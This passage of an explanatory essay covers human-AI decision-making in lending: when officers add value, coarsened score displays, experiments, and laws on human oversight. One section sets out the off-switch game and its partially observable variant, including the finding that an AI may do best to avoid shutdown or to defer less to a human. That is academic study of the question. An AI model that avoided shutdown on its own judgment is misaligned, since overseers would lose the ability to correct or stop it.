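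Passing the case to the agent is strictly worthwhile only if her evidence could lead her to either decision and the employer would agree with whichever she made if it knew what she knew. A bad sign must therefore take her probability below both her threshold and the employer's, and a good sign must take it above both.

Suppose the lender wants to approve loans with a repayment probability above 50%, but Beth, who gets blamed for defaults, approves only above 75%. If the AI's score is 60%, a good sign raises her estimate to 82% and a bad one lowers it to 33%. The lender would agree with her decision either way, so it should give her the case, because she will be right 75% of the time and the AI only 60%. If the score is 85%, a bad sign lowers her estimate only to 65%, and she refuses a loan the lender would want approved. The lender should let the AI decide this case alone, because it will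 be right 85% of the time and Beth still only 75%.

If an officer had to decide every case, this lender would therefore make ten fewer correct decisions in every 100 at a score of 85%. The paper proves that requiring a human to decide always makes decisions worse at some scores, unless her threshold is the same as the employer's or one of her possible signals settles the question completely.

Better evidence can even make such an officer less useful. At a score of 80%, an equally cautious officer whose signs are right only 55% of the time approves everyone, because a bad sign only lowers her probability to 77%. She is right 80% of the time. If her signs were right 60% of the time, a bad one would lower her probability to 73%, so she would refuse applicants with bad signs and be right only 60% of the time.

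The $V(x)$ test would detect these losses too, because it counts wrong decisions whatever their cause. But the lender could also prevent them without automating the decision, by no longer blaming Beth for defaults that were worth risking. She would then use the lender's threshold and never do worse than the AI on average.

Some public agencies already use scores to divide cases between an algorithm and a person. The child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm that gives reports of maltreatment a risk score. If the score is above certain levels, the system automatically selects the report for follow-up. Otherwise a social worker sees the score and decides whether to follow up.

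### How a slightly better AI can worsen decisions

In *Working with AI*, Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024) study a decision-maker who minds a mistake less if the AI made it too. They find that a small improvement in the AI can then lead to a sudden drop in accuracy.

In one example, restated in terms of loans, 60% of applicants repay, the loan officer's reading is right 80% of the time and the AI's recommendation is right 75% of the time. The errors in the two are independent, given whether the applicant repays. The officer is right most often, 81% of the time, if she refuses only when both her reading and the AI's recommendation are unfavourable.

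Now suppose she gains 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 if she and the AI are both wrong, and loses 3 if she alone is wrong. When her reading is favourable but the AI recommends refusal, the applicant has a two-thirds chance of repaying. Approving gives her an average of $\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-3) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$ points. Refusing gives her $\tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1)$, which is also $-\tfrac{1}{3}$. If the AI becomes slightly more accurate, she will prefer to refuse. She then follows the AI in every case, and her accuracy falls from 81% to 75%. The lender would be better off than with the weaker version only if the AI were right more than 81% of the time.

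Lagziel and Tsodikovich call this point the dependency threshold. It exists only if the officer minds being wrong alone more than she values being right alone. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how common this attitude is. The bail judges Albright studied, who became more lenient when an algorithm recommended leniency, may have had a similar motive.

Just above the threshold, the officer could add about six correct decisions in every 100, and would if the lender treated her mistakes the same whether or not the AI shared them. But a lender that ran the $V(x)$ test there would find that she did exactly as well as the AI. It might conclude that she had nothing to add and automate her job.

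### Reasons to keep people who add nothing to single cases

A lender may want to keep officers who fail all these tests because they are useful in other ways, but few of those uses require a person to decide every application.

The AI may start to fail, perhaps because a recession begins or a data supplier changes the format of a field. If the repayment rate at a score of 90% fell to 80%, the lender would need the outcomes of about 85 such loans to have a good chance of noticing the drop, and those outcomes may take a year to arrive. An officer who reads applications might see within days that the income field is empty or that many applicants have just lost their jobs. She can do this by reading a random sample, but she needs the authority to stop the system.

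Refused applicants also need someone to hear their objections. An officer may have nothing to add to the AI's score when she reads the file, but an applicant who complains can tell her something that isn't in the file, such as that the debts listed belong to someone else with the same name. She then has residual information. This is a reason to have people handle appeals, and to tell applicants enough about the decision for them to spot an error.

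Companies also remain liable for what their AI does. Lagziel and Tsodikovich recount that in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada accountable for incorrect information from its chatbot, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Someone at the lender therefore needs to be responsible for the system as a whole. Having an officer sign each loan does little to meet that need, and she gets the blame even if she has no real chance to change the decision.

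Officers who never decide a case will probably lose the skill they need to take over when the AI breaks down. Letting Anna decide real applications would keep her in practice, but it would mean 12.8 fewer correct decisions per 100. The lender could instead ask her to write down what she would do on some of the files and then let the AI decide them. This takes only her time and gives the lender the data it needs to test whether her judgment has begun to add anything to the AI's.

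The last reason is the selective labels problem. If an AI that decides alone gives a group of applicants a score of 30% when 60% of them would repay, it will refuse them all, and the lender will never see the outcomes that would reveal the mistake. An officer who sometimes overrides the AI produces some of these outcomes by accident, but the lender can get them more cheaply by approving a few refused applicants at random. About 20 such loans would usually expose an error this large. If the lender gains or loses $100 on each loan and the score of 30% was right, the 20 loans will cost it about $800.

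### When a veto is only nominal

An officer may have the right to overrule the AI but be unable to use that right. If she sees only the recommendation, she has nothing to base an objection on. If she has a minute per file, she can't look for the forged payslip that would justify an objection. And if the penalty for being wrong alone is heavy, she may go along with the AI even when she has good evidence against it, as in Lagziel and Tsodikovich's example.

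A low override rate doesn't prove that a veto is nominal, since someone who knows nothing the AI doesn't should hardly ever override it. A better test is for the lender to slip files with forged payslips and high scores into an officer's queue and count how many she stops. If she stops none out of 20, she probably catches fewer than one in seven, and the lender shouldn't rely on her to catch forgeries.

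### When the AI should defer to the person

Sometimes the person knows something the AI doesn't, and the AI should defer. This is most likely when the question is what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human stop it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

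Suppose an AI can accept a loan on a customer's behalf. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the loan is worth $100 to her and a 20% chance that it would leave her $300 worse off, because it doesn't know how much she dislikes debt. Accepting at once is worth $20 on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. If it asks her first and she knows her own mind, she will accept only if the loan is good for her, which is worth $80. The AI therefore does $60 better by asking. If $U$ is the value of the action to the person, the general formula for the gain from deferring is

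$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

This can't be negative, for the same reason that, in Good's theorem, free evidence can't hurt someone who uses it well. It is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. An AI with this goal would therefore have no reason to disable its off switch.

The argument weakens if the person makes mistakes. If the customer chooses correctly with probability $r$ whatever the loan is worth to her, asking is worth $80r - 60(1-r)$ dollars, which is better than accepting at once only if $r$ is above 57%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also show that an AI that is certain what the person wants should defer only if she never errs. An overconfident AI may therefore fail to defer when it should.

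The result also assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that an AI may do best to avoid shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational human. The customer might refuse a good loan, for example, because she doesn't know about a discount the AI has found. Garber and colleagues also show that when the AI and the human can exchange only a limited amount of information, communication sometimes makes the AI defer less.

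### Legal limits on full automation

The law may prevent an employer from automating a decision even where the AI does better alone. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* treats the 2021 proposal for this article as a duty to pass every case to a human. That reading seems too strict, because people can have the power to intervene in any case without deciding all of them.

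These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California has a narrower but more direct limit. Under SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, along with a law that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. In 2025 he had vetoed a broader bill that also covered decisions such as hiring and promotion. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) says SB 947 takes effect on 1 July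 2027, but another article in the same publication says 1 January.

SB 947 also requires a human reviewer to corroborate a decision when the employer relies primarily, but not solely, on an automated system. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, the employer may not use the system's output. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds from the personnel file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't fire or discipline the employee based on the AI's output.

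In that example, the reviewer knows something the AI missed. But the law also lets her corroborate the decision using the information behind the AI's output. If she only rereads the timecards, she may catch an error in how the AI read them, but she learns nothing new about why the employee was absent. An employer that treats her agreement with the AI as an independent opinion counts the same evidence twice.

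## Choosing what to show a person who must keep the final say

A lender whose loan officers must make every decision can still choose what appears on their screens. A perfect reasoner never does worse with more information, so showing the full AI score would suit officers who reasoned perfectly. Real officers often override good scores, and training may not fix this. Dreyfuss and Hoong conclude from earlier research that teaching people to reason better about probabilities mostly fails unless the training is very extensive, and that any benefit stays within the field where they learned it.

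Their alternative is calibrated coarsening, in which the lender replaces the score with a few categories and chooses the cut-offs so that officers make better decisions. Categories are already common. Some American courts see a defendant's risk as a number from 1 to 6, and the dental platform VideaAI colours disease risk in three bands. But according to Dreyfuss and Hoong, designers often choose such categories by rule of thumb.

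### How a vaguer answer can help

An officer who sees a score of 51% will override it if she has even a slight doubt about the applicant. If the screen instead shows only "yes" for every score above 50%, she can't tell a 51% from a 95%. She will treat the "yes" as a typical score in that range, and her slight doubt won't be enough to make her refuse.

Suppose half of all applicants repay, the action threshold is 50%, and the AI gives scores of 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% equally often. The officer has no residual information, but she is prone to correlation neglect. As before, her own reading of 30% and the AI's score of 60% bring her to 39%, so she wrongly refuses. If she sees only a "yes" for scores above 50%, she knows that 75% of such applicants repay. Multiplying those odds by her own gives a probability of 56%, so she approves. She still counts the same facts twice, but this no longer changes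 her decision.

The table shows what she does with each reading.

| Her own reading | Sees 60% | Sees 90% | Sees "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| 25% to 40% | Refuses | Approves | Approves |
| 10% to 25% | Refuses | Approves | Refuses |
| Under 10% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

With readings between 25% and 40%, the "yes" makes her approve applicants with a score of 60% whom she would otherwise refuse. With readings between 10% and 25%, it makes her refuse applicants with a score of 90% whom she would otherwise approve. Each of those refusals does four times as much harm as an extra approval does good, because the refusal lowers her chance of being right from 90% to 10%, while the approval raises it from 40% to 60%.

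The display therefore helps only if the extra approvals are more than four times as common as the extra refusals. They may well be, because an officer who reads the same file as the AI will rarely think very badly of an applicant with a score of 90%. If the "yes" leads to 20 extra approvals and 2 extra refusals, she gains 4 correct decisions and loses 1.6.

### If the lender knew her reading

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the officer's use of the score departs from Bayes' rule, a lender that knew her reading of each application could always find a yes/no cut-off that works better than showing her the full score. They assume that a higher score never lowers her estimate, and that her estimate after a "yes" is some average of the estimates she would have made after each of the scores that produce a "yes".

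The best cut-off is then the one closest to the correct cut-off at which she still follows the message. Suppose her reading is 25% and the scores above 50% are 60%, 70% and 90%, all equally common. If she saw the scores, she would approve only the applicants with 90%. If everyone above 50% got a "yes", the message would bring her estimate to only 48%, so she would refuse them all. If the lender raises the cut-off to 65%, a "yes" means an average score of 80% and brings her estimate to 57%. She then approves the applicants with 70% as well as those with 90%.

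An officer who gives the AI's evidence too much weight is easier to help. If she would refuse without the AI, a "yes" at the correct cut-off persuades her and a "no" confirms her view, so she always makes the right decision.

In practice, a lender would have to ask for the officer's reading before every decision and set a new cut-off each time. Her answers might also be inaccurate. Most lenders will therefore need one cut-off for all applications.

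### Why the AI-only threshold is nearly the best cut-off

Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, under two conditions, the best single cut-off is close to the AI-only threshold, which is the right cut-off for someone who knows only the score.

If the lender raises the cut-off slightly, applicants right at the cut-off move from "yes" to "no", which changes the decision only if their officers follow the message. Both messages also become a little more favourable, since the average score behind each rises, so a few officers who would have refused will approve. At the best cut-off, these effects cancel out.

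The conditions make both effects small at the AI-only threshold:

1. A small change in the cut-off hardly affects who follows the message. Either officers barely react to the change, or few of them have readings near the point where they would switch.
2. The applicants whose officers follow the message are typical. Among applicants at the cut-off, approval is worth about the same on average for this group as for everyone.

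At the AI-only threshold, approving an applicant is worth zero on average. By the second condition, it is also worth about zero for the applicants whose officers follow the message, so moving them from "yes" to "no" changes almost nothing. The first condition takes care of the officers who switch. If $\varepsilon$ measures how far the conditions are from holding exactly, $\hat{t}$ is the AI-only threshold and $t^*$ is the best cut-off, then

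$$|t^* - \hat{t}| \leq C\varepsilon$$

for some constant $C$. The proof also assumes that the lender's payoff, plotted against the cut-off, is a smooth curve with a single peak.

The second condition holds exactly when officers have no residual information. All applicants with the same score then have the same chance of repaying, so any group of them is typical. The first condition still depends on the officers. In the example where raising the cut-off from 50% to 65% changed the officer's response, it would fail if many readings were close to 25%. Dreyfuss and Hoong expect the first condition to hold in many workplaces. In their simulations, the best cut-off was usually at or near the AI-only threshold.

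### The experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this on their 149 US loan specialists between 3 October and 4 November 2024. After ten practice applications, each specialist decided on 50 more, ten with each of five displays, in random order. That made 7,450 decisions. The specialists' action threshold was 50% and they had no residual information, so the best cut-off in theory was also about 50%.

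| What the specialist saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no", cut-off at 50% | 73.8% |
| The full AI score | 69.8% |
| "Yes" or "no", cut-off at 30% | 68.8% |
| No AI | 67.8% |
| "Yes" or "no", cut-off at 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI 82%. Showing the full score was not clearly better than having no AI. The cut-offs at 30% and 70% did no better, so simplifying the score is not enough. The test included only three cut-offs, so it can't show whether 50% is better than 45% or 60%.

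The gain of 4.0 percentage points over the full score is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 7.3 points. It falls to 2.9 points after adjusting for chance differences between the applications specialists saw with each display. A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise. Hoong and Dreyfuss aimed for 300 participants in their public plan for the experiment, *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (2024).

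They also overstate how much the yes/no display helped. They say in the introduction that it closed 40% of the gap between people's accuracy with the full score and the AI's own accuracy, and in the results section that it closed more than a third. By their own figures, it closed 4.0 of 12.2 points, or just under a third. They also say it closed more than half of the gap between people's accuracy with no AI and the AI's accuracy, but it closed 6.0 of 14.2 points, or 42%.

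The specialists remained eight points less accurate than the AI because they still overrode many of its messages. On average, they followed the yes/no display when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and relied on their own judgment outside that range. The display helped mainly by getting them to approve good applicants they would otherwise have refused. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full score, saving about three seconds per application.

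The specialists could choose their display for two further decisions. Fewer than half (69) chose the full score, while 45 wanted a yes/no message and 35 wanted no AI. Yet those who chose the full score were willing to pay more for a yes/no message (an average of 3.1 cents per case) than for the score (2.5 cents). Many would have set the cut-off above 50%, although a 70% cut-off had the worst results in the test. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that lenders train their staff to pick out clearly good applicants.

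Some specialists may do better with a different cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong fitted a statistical model to each person's decisions and used it to predict their accuracy with each display. The model assigned 55% of people to the 50% cut-off, 30% to the 70% cut-off and 15% to the 30% cut-off. It predicted that these personal cut-offs would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. This prediction is based on ten decisions per person with each display. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) is the registry entry for a second experiment, designed to test personal cut-offs against the universal one. The entry, last updated on 31 May 2025, lists the experiment as ongoing and contains no results.

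### Why fact-checkers gained nothing

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, three averaged scores worked about as well as the full score, as the researchers had predicted. The curve of people's accuracy against the score was convex, meaning it bent upwards.

Suppose people are right 64% of the time when they see a score of 60% and 80% of the time when they see a score of 90%. If the two scores are equally common, people are right 72% of the time on average. Replacing both scores with 75% helps only if people are right more than 72% of the time when they see 75%. They won't be if the curve of accuracy against score is convex, so merging scores can't help in that case, as long as accuracy depends only on the number people see.

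Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to what people knew. The AI had everything the loan specialists had, while the fact-checkers could find new evidence on the web. This explains well why merging scores does more harm in fact-checking. Someone who knows nothing the AI doesn't needs only a yes/no message at the right cut-off. Beth's signs do add information to the AI's, so she can lose a lot if she gets only that message.

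Suppose 100 applicants have a score of 45% and another 100 have a score of 5%. If Beth sees the scores, she approves the applicants with a 45% score and a good sign, of whom 71% repay. She makes 20 more correct decisions this way than by refusing everyone. If the screen shows only "no" for all 200 applicants, a good sign raises the chance of repayment only to 50%, so she gains nothing by using it.

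Differences in information explain less of the benefit. The fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight compared with their own findings, so merging scores could also have corrected some of their mistakes.

Differences between the participants are a weaker explanation. Most of the specialists came from job sites, while the fact-checkers came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. But about a quarter of the specialists also came from Prolific, and the main results held when those specialists were excluded. Professional experience doesn't seem to explain why AI help works either, since specialists with fewer years of experience gained more from AI help.

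The two groups had similar goals, as both earned the same bonus for either kind of correct answer. The researchers' goals differed more. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the best system of any kind, including ones in which the AI decides some cases alone, while Dreyfuss and Hoong assumed that a person decides. Letting the AI decide every case would have done better than any of their displays.

The wording may matter too. The specialists saw "yes" or "no", which sounds like advice. Agarwal and colleagues showed every message as a probability to avoid such effects. A "yes" with a cut-off at 30% did not help the specialists, so the word alone can't explain their improvement, but the wording may have added to the effect of a good cut-off. A lender could test this by showing some officers "yes" and others the average score behind it.

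The results may also conflict less than they seem to. By a rough calculation, the fact-checking experiment is consistent with a gain of up to about one point from merging scores, and the adjusted loan result is consistent with a gain as small as 0.2 points. A true gain of one point in both settings would fit the data. Dreyfuss and Hoong plan experiments in which the person has information that the AI lacks, such as an interview, and these should show how much the overlap in information matters.

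### When categories lose nothing

Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, studies a well-meaning sender, such as a hospital reporting a test result to a patient who tends to expect the worst. He proves that the sender can achieve the best possible outcome only with categories that are both safe and lossless. Categories are safe if the receiver takes the right action despite his bias, and lossless if they keep the full value of the original information for someone who uses it correctly.

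By these definitions, the specialists' yes/no display with a 50% cut-off was lossless but not safe. Anyone who followed every message would have been right 82% of the time, the same as with the full scores, but many specialists did not. A lender could make "yes" safer by reserving it for scores above 90%, which few officers would override. But the display would no longer be lossless, because an applicant with a score of 60% would get a "no".

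Braghieri also proves that biased reasoning is hardest to correct this way in decisions where information is most valuable. A careful display may therefore help lenders least in the decisions for which they most need the AI.

*Inform and persuade* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It models an expert who chooses what evidence a biased person will see, such as a doctor choosing between two tests for an enzyme deficiency that makes some malaria drugs dangerous. In this model, better information can do harm, but full disclosure is still best.

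A loan example shows how both can be true. Suppose two-thirds of applicants repay, the threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment, and the officer gives the AI's evidence double weight. As before, she wrongly refuses anyone whose true chance is between 50% and 59%. A crude AI gives half the applicants a 60% chance and the other half 73%. She approves them all and is right 67% of the time. A better AI gives half the applicants 55% and the other half 78%. She now refuses the first group, and her accuracy falls to 62%. A perfect AI would give only 0% or 100%, so she would make no errors.

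In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, full disclosure means revealing the outcome itself. No lender can do that, because no AI knows for certain who will repay. A lender can show an imperfect score in full, but this can do worse than showing a coarser version of it.

### Giving advice only when the AI is confident

Officers who follow recommendations to avoid blame need a different display. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model people who face an extra penalty for mistakes they make when they go against the AI's advice. As Dreyfuss and Hoong describe the result, the AI should recommend an action only when the score is very high or very low, and otherwise show the score alone.

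Suppose Beth sees a bad sign for an applicant with a score of 60%. Given both, the chance of repayment is 33%, so she should refuse. If the screen shows "yes", she may approve anyway, because going against the AI's advice would be risky for her. If it shows only the 60% score, she has no recommendation to go against.

Showing a single "yes" for every score above 50% would make this problem worse. A lender therefore needs to know whether its officers' more common mistake is overriding the AI or following it against their own good evidence.

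### Showing facts or explanations

The lender could also highlight the most important facts in the file instead of showing a score. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that choose a few facts to show for each case. An officer can check these facts and combine them with what she knows. She can't tell from a score whether the AI has already counted the applicant's short employment record.

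The best facts to show depend on how the reader interprets the selection. A sophisticated reader considers why the algorithm chose these facts and what the missing ones might be, while a naive reader takes the facts at face value and fills in the rest with her best guess. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, and that the best selection for sophisticated readers can be impractical to compute. They recommend designing for naive readers.

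They tested this in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also beat showing all 43 facts other than the price, because the algorithm could leave out details that would have misled the reader. No people took part, and in the model the algorithm has the complete record of each case. An AI that doesn't know whether an applicant will repay would have to judge which facts are misleading by whether they conflict with its own estimate, which may be wrong.

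Explanations can change what a loan officer wants as well as what she believes. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit. An accuracy test would count many of these overrides as mistakes, but participants may have willingly given up some profit to avoid discrimination.

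When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these seemed purely financial or when Chan hid the borrowers' demographic details. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have complemented their own information and made them more accurate. A lender that offers explanations only on request should therefore not conclude that the explanations are useless because few officers ask for them. If it wants officers to notice discrimination, it should show them the explanations by default.

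### Is this manipulation?

A yes/no display works partly because the officer can't see that an applicant scored 51%. If she would have refused him had she seen it, she could object that the lender steered her into a decision she didn't want to make.

Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that their method doesn't deceive anyone, because the designer announces the rule in advance. Their specialists knew the cut-off and how often each message had been right, and could look both up again at any time. Every "yes" was also true, unlike an inflated score.

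This answers the charge of lying but not the complaint about consent. The specialists could not ask for the score behind a "yes", and 69 of them would have preferred to see it. An officer can know where the cut-off is without knowing that her employer chose it to stop her from overriding the AI. The lender should tell her that too, because a display that works only while officers don't know its purpose would be hard to defend.

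How much consent matters also depends on whose decision it is. The officer is lending her employer's money for its purposes, so the employer has a good claim to choose her tools. Braghieri's patient, however, is deciding about his own body. He may have his own reasons for treating a 51% chance differently from a 95% chance, and a hospital that hides the difference makes that choice for him. The hospital could show a category first and give the number to anyone who asks, although this would weaken the effect on the people who ask.

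### Users with different stakes

A yes/no message is based on one action threshold, so it can be useless to someone with a different threshold. Suppose AI scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One lender gains $100 on a good loan and loses $100 on a bad one, so its threshold is 50%. Another gains the same on a good loan but loses $400 on a bad one, so its threshold is 80%. Both lenders' officers reason correctly and have no information beyond the AI's. The table shows each lender's profit from 100 applicants.

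| Display | Lender with a 50% threshold | Lender with an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no", cut-off at 50% | $2,500 | $0 |
| "Yes" or "no", cut-off at 80% | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| Three bands, cut-offs at 50% and 80% | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Full score | $2,500 | $1,000 |

If the cut-off for a "yes" is 50%, the stricter lender refuses everyone because a "yes" is too weak evidence for it. Raising the cut-off to 80% makes the other lender miss all the profitable applicants between 50% and 80%. Showing whether an applicant falls below 50%, between 50% and 80%, or above 80% works for both lenders.

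But extra bands undo some of the pooling that helps biased officers. The middle band has an average score of 65%, compared with 75% for a single "yes". An officer with correlation neglect would follow the single "yes" if her own reading was at least 25%, but would approve someone in the middle band only if her reading was at least 35%. Software that stores the full score and sets a separate cut-off for each lender avoids this problem, and could also vary the cut-off by kind of loan.

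A yes/no message is not enough if the officer also has to set an interest rate, because an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying should not get the same terms as one with a 95% chance.

### Choosing a cut-off and checking it again

A lender that wants to try a yes/no display can follow these steps:

1. Calculate the action threshold from the gain on a good loan and the loss on a bad one.
2. Use past outcomes to find the AI score at which the repayment rate reaches that threshold, and put the cut-off there.
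3. Test whether the officers have residual information. If their readings should change many decisions, keep the full score or use more bands.
4. Compare the yes/no display with the full score, and with a higher and a lower cut-off, by assigning applications to the displays at random. Use old applications with known outcomes, as Dreyfuss and Hoong did, since new applicants whom officers refuse will have none.
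5. Adopt the yes/no display only if it leads to better decisions than the full score, and store the score behind every message.

The comparison needs about 2,000 decisions with each display to detect a gain of four percentage points, and about 8,000 to detect a gain of two. A small lender may therefore have to use the AI-only threshold without being able to check whether it is the best one for its officers.

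The lender should repeat these steps whenever the AI, the loan terms or the applicants change. Suppose most applicants marked "yes" scored about 90% before a recession and about 60% after it. The cut-off may still be correct, but a "yes" is now weaker evidence, and officers who notice this will override it more often.

Officers may also change their behaviour as they get used to the display. The specialists in the experiment made only ten decisions with each display, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last. The lender can find out by continuing to show the full score for a small random share of applications and comparing the results every few months.
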